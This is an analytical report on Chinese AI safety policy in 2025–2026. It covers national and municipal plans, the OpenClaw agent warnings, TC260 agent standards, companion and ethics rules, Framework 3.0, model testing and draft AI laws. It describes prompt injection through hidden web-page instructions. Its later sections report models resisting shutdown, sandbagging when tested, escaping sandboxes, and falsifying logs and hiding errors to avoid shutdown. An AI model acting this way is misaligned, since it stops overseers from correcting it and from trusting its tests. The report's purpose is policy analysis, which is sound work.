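*Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and seven other bodies, including the CAC, has two full items on safety. These repeat much of item 14 of the August Opinions and add some methods. For example, the eight bodies want companies to reduce hallucination by improving knowledge bases and correcting errors in training data. They also plan guidelines for reporting and sharing information about AI risks within the sector, which the August Opinions do not mention. On grading, evaluation and emergency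 response, they promise only to "research and formulate" standards.

The strictest safety rules are in CAC and NDRC's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), a plan with no targets for government offices that want to use AI themselves. For common tasks such as answering the public's questions or drafting documents, offices should use only models whose providers have registered them with the CAC. AI must stay in a "supportive" role. Offices must test a system before launch, fix the faults they find, warn users of its limits, prepare an emergency plan and report incidents. They must keep state secrets out of unclassified models. County governments should normally use the systems of the level above instead of building their own.

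The state can more easily be strict here because it is the customer and does not restrict companies' freedom to sell to anyone else. Even so, the CAC and NDRC describe the guidelines as a "basic reference". They cite the decisions of the Party and the State Council in general, but not the Opinions by name.

Chongqing wrote two plans. In the December 2025 plan, the municipal government gave safety one short paragraph, in which it promised test platforms for models and agents, graded management and better monitoring of data leaks. But unlike the State Council, it made particular offices responsible, led by the city's internet regulator.

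In July 2026, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) set 13 targets for 2030. Illegal information is to make up no more than 5% of training data, and at least 90% of what models generate is to pass a content check. The plan labels these two targets "binding" (约束性) and the other eleven, including a 90% adoption rate, only "expected" (预期性), which on paper ranks safety above adoption.

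According to a note under the table, all the targets are for guidance and policy reference. The two thresholds match those in the February 2024 TC260 document that AI providers already follow when they test their own systems. Both measure whether content is acceptable under Chinese rules, which include political censorship, so a model could meet them and still invent medical advice or help someone write malware.

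The rest of the July plan's safety chapter is better. The city promises strict entry requirements for high-risk uses and lighter treatment for low-risk ones, regular checks on open-source models, and limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents. It also wants a "circuit breaker" and "one-click control", both of which appear in Framework 2.0. This suggests that the framework's ideas can reach a city government within a year without a law requiring them. None of these promises includes a number.

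### The Five-Year Plan and the NDRC's report

In March 2026 the national legislature met to consider the 15th Five-Year Plan, which shapes budgets and officials' incentives. The previous plan mentioned AI safety technology only briefly. The new one has safety provisions in several sections, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). They include stronger algorithm registration and security assessment, better laws and ethics guidelines, and risk management throughout an AI system's life. The only dangers the plan specifies are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Employment gets more attention, with plans to monitor AI's effect on jobs and retrain workers.

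The plan repeats the promise of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China traces this language to Xi's speech of April 2025, but it also appears in item 14 of the Opinions, and the newsletter finds that many of the plan's passages on AI development match the Opinions almost word for word. The drafters could have taken the safety language from either source. In practice the source may not matter much, because officials now have the promise in a document that runs to 2030.

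They had not yet fulfilled it. At the same meetings Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an emergency mechanism for AI involving several government departments and regular drills, which suggests that no working mechanism existed yet.

The NDRC also submitted its annual report, in which it said it wanted to advance AI legislation and speed up "the construction of an AI safety risk prevention and control framework". The previous year's report had referred only briefly to integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications. The new wording is a little more specific, and it implies that the framework was still unfinished more than six months after the Opinions.

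## AI agents, binding rules and frontier risks, February to December 2026

In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through China, and Chinese agencies had to try out monitoring and warnings on a real product. OpenClaw is open-source software that people install on their own computer or on a rented server. It can read web pages, handle files and run other programs for them, so a mistake or an attack can do serious damage.

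### The OpenClaw warnings

According to AI Safety in China, the vulnerability database of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the first alert on 5 February, citing "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March CNCERT warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. Someone who asks OpenClaw to summarise such a page could lose private files. CNCERT also warned of malicious plugins, known software flaws, and agents that misunderstand what their users want. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (OpenClaw's logo is a lobster), which added that the agent could spread misinformation.

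The manual drew over 1 million views on RedNote, a social network, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. CNCERT later wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a practice guide on how to install, configure, use and remove the software. Researchers from CAICT and two universities disclosed a flaw and supplied a patch.

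The OpenClaw warnings are fairly good evidence that Chinese agencies can spot ordinary software dangers and tell the public about them, though about five weeks passed between the first alert and CNCERT's fuller warning. They are weaker evidence that anyone became safer, because views and forwards do not measure how many people changed their settings. The warnings and the draft guide were only advice. No single provider controlled OpenClaw, and anyone who had copied it could keep running an unsafe version. The AI Industry Alliance, an industry body, therefore concentrated on the cloud companies that host agents, collecting good practices and testing their platforms. Those companies are probably the best place to apply pressure, but this approach does not reach people who run the agent at home.

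### TC260's plans for agent standards

On 20 March TC260 set up an AI Safety Working Group. Until then a group on emerging technologies had handled AI safety alongside subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the new group, and its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for working with other countries on recognising each other's test results.

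TC260's priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, are more ordinary:

- grading AI applications by risk
- measuring how mature an organisation's safety capability is
- chatbots that imitate people
- agents
- guardrails, which block harmful inputs and outputs
- data security and personal information

The list does not include weapons or loss of control, although the work on agents could cover loss of control. By April 2026, TC260 had still not updated its list of planned standards to match version 2.0 of its risk framework.

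A 90-page TC260 report on agents followed in the spring. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats across these stages, with countermeasures for each. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data, tools used without permission, and one failure setting off others. But the report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

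The report also proposes eight new standards and makes six of them priorities for the next one to two years. They include a basic security framework, testing methods, rules for agents that work together, and a scheme for classifying agent applications. On that timetable, some of the six may not appear until 2028, long after millions of Chinese people have started using agents.

### Ethics committees and AI companions

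Two sets of measures issued in April 2026 bind companies. The first, from MIIT and nine other bodies on 2 April, requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they go ahead. An institution can hand the review to an outside service centre. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts.

The second, from the CAC and four other agencies on 10 April, covers AI companions, meaning chatbots that act as a friend, partner or relative. It took effect on 15 July. The agencies changed both texts after the draft stage:

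| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics: who needs a committee | Institutions "where conditions permit" | The exception is gone |
| Ethics: outside centres | Role in the second review unclear | May do either review, but not both for one project |
| Companions: scope | All "human-like" AI | Only services offering continuous emotional interaction, not tutoring or office tools |
| Companions: a user at risk of suicide | A person must take over the conversation | The provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
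| Companions: children | One "minor mode" | Several modes by age, parental consent under 14, and no virtual partners or relatives for minors |

The ethics rules became slightly stricter, while the companion rules became easier for companies to meet, except where children are concerned. AI Safety in China had expected the agencies to drop the duties that companies would struggle to meet at scale. Under the draft's suicide provision, for example, a trained person might have spoken to the user, whereas a provider could probably comply with the final text by sending an automatic message and calling a relative.

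The ethics measures are the closest China has come to the "forward-looking assessment" promised in item 14, because the review takes place before the work begins. Their weakness is that a company's own committee can judge its projects. Much also depends on supporting standards, which CAICT and another standards institute have said they will write. CAICT is also considering opening a review centre, and would then be helping to set the rules for a service it provides. Implementation was still at an early stage in late August, when an MIIT vice minister said the authorities were organising trials of ethics review in several cities, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

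### What regulators can enforce

The binding rules give regulators more power over what a service offers than over how a model behaves. If a company sells a virtual girlfriend to a 15-year-old, the CAC can cite an article that forbids it. The older rules on generative AI have a similar emphasis, and companies test under them mainly for unacceptable content. Regulators have no equally specific article to cite if they learn that a coding agent has hidden its mistakes from its testers.

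The CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents in May. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, says developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The agencies list "operational loss of control" among the risks, along with poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. The guidelines are closer to model safety than anything in the companion rules. But the duty to improve is hard to enforce without a minimum level, and TC260 had only just proposed the standards that might set one.

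### Framework 3.0 and the turn to frontier risks

From July onwards, senior officials spoke about frontier risks much more directly than the State Council had in the Opinions. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". On 10 September AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. Three days later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen also wanted China to quickly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). This implies that Chen thought China still lacked such a system a year after the State Council had ordered ministries to build up monitoring, warning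 and response.

On 14 September, TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which keeps version 2.0's three classes of risk and its criteria for grading them. The biggest change concerns loss of control. Version 2.0 treated it as a possible future in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, copies itself and seeks power. Version 3.0 keeps escape from human control among the derivative risks, but also lists related behaviour among the inherent risks, as a fault that models already have. A model may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions.

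A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models, told to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and carried on working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. In some cases a model broke out of its isolated environment and into real outside systems to get a better test score. According to the box, such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests can be trusted.

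Chinese researchers had found similar behaviour. AI Safety in China describes a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, which gave ten leading models tasks they could complete only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors. Better reasoning did not help, because it only replaced strategic deception with rule-breaking that the models openly justified. A Fudan University team found that weaker agents tended to cause harm through incompetence and stronger ones by disguising what they did.

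Version 3.0 also has a separate category for agents and a nine-page appendix on managing their risks. It says an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack a computer system, which could cause a large incident without warning. The preface adds that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed human control. The document also says that outsiders cannot easily audit a closed model's safety mechanisms, while users can remove those of an open model, and its developer cannot repair every copy.

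TC260 still calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It also counts foreign export controls on chips and software as a supply-chain safety risk, which shows how broad the term *anquan* ("safety" or "security") can be. Like version 2.0, the framework creates no legal duties.

Framework 3.0 is only loosely connected to the Opinions. The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), traces the series to the Global AI Governance Initiative and does not mention the Opinions. The same was true of the announcement for version 2.0. But the framework's fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, repeats the phrase on monitoring, warning and emergency response from item 14 of the Opinions. The drafters applied that phrase to loss of control, a danger the State Council had left out. The AI agents of 2026 explain this change better than the Opinions do.

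### Who tests the models

New official tests do not yet reflect this change. On 13 July a research centre under MIIT invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Deception and loss of control are not among them. The centre plans to combine automated attacks on the models with human checks, and to cover 31 risks in five categories. The TC260 document of February 2024, which companies already use for their own tests, also has 31 risks in five categories. The benchmark therefore probably starts from the same list, which is mostly about content. The benchmark could still help measure hallucination and resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring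 its safety rules.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform evaluates models independently of their developers. Its report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July. By 12 August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from the new version, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

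In an August test at the UK's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of its test environment. The finding came from a foreign government's institute, which suggests a gap in China's own public testing.

Some Chinese companies have added precautions. AI Safety in China reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September, a new safety department at ByteDance in mid-October, and curbs on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks later that month. It is unclear how much official pressure contributed.

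### Export controls and cooperation abroad

China also introduced new export controls on AI in October. They could affect safety, because stopping a dangerous model from leaving the country can limit who misuses it. But publishing a model online in effect exports it to everyone, so a strict control would end the open releases that the State Council promised to support in item 11. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad of Concordia AI concluded at the end of October that the new controls would not end open models.

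Even strict export controls would be only loosely a safety measure. They limit which foreigners can obtain a technology, but they do not make a model less likely to deceive its users or help with an attack inside China. A government can use them just as well to protect a commercial lead.

The State Administration for Market Regulation has one concrete result from joint work with other countries. It said on 24 November that China and several other countries had written a guideline on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and model "poisoning", according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The regulator calls it the first international standards proposal of its kind, but a proposal falls short of the joint risk assessment that the Opinions promise. China and the United States also began an AI dialogue in May.

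Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports that on 3 November the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng called for countries to coordinate on reporting vulnerabilities, warning of risks and responding to them. Wang said a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international incident. The model was probably GLM-5.2, which the American company Hugging Face used to analyse a July break-in by escaped OpenAI agents.

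### Is China ready for an AI law?

Legal scholars have produced several quite different drafts of a general AI law. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined a fourth version of its model law in spring 2026. The group wants developers to monitor and assess their models for "extreme safety risks", including catastrophes that begin with loss of control, and wants the same duties to apply to agents. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, who published their draft in 2024, now also want emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks.

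Nanjing University scholars took a different approach in their April 2026 draft. It is 13 pages long, while the other two are about 30 each, and it leaves the details to later regulations. It bans some uses, such as terrorism and the manipulation of minors, and classes others as high-risk, including those in medicine, finance, hiring and the courts. It grades risk mostly by use, although a system's ability to spread content or make decisions on a large scale can also count. In October a Zhejiang University group added a fourth draft.

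The case against a general law is that AI changes too fast. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that "conditions are not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid. The objection has some merit, since a law written in August 2025 around the concerns in the Opinions might have covered hallucination at length and agents only briefly. But the Nanjing draft largely answers it, because a short law can establish who is responsible for what and leave the technical rules to documents that regulators can revise every year.

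Officials have moved towards promising an AI law. In March the justice minister promised only to speed up research on AI legislation. On 31 July the NDRC's spokesperson said China would speed up the legislative process for an "AI Law", as IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported. At the 3 November press conference Wang promised faster work on "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation, much more than the State Council had promised in the Opinions. But China still had no national law dedicated to AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day.

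Wang also announced safety standards and ethics codes for AI at every stage from research to use. National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026), the fullest account, reports that the NDRC plans regular reviews of whether the rules still fit the technology, and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out AI under supervision with some room for error. On jobs, Wang promised closer monitoring and a stronger social safety net. The human resources ministry had said in July that it would speed up a system for assessing AI's impact on employment.

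Wang set no deadline for the law or the standards. Wang said the state would "resolutely" punish people who use AI to break the law, but would only "encourage" (推动) developers and operators to disclose risks promptly and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative.
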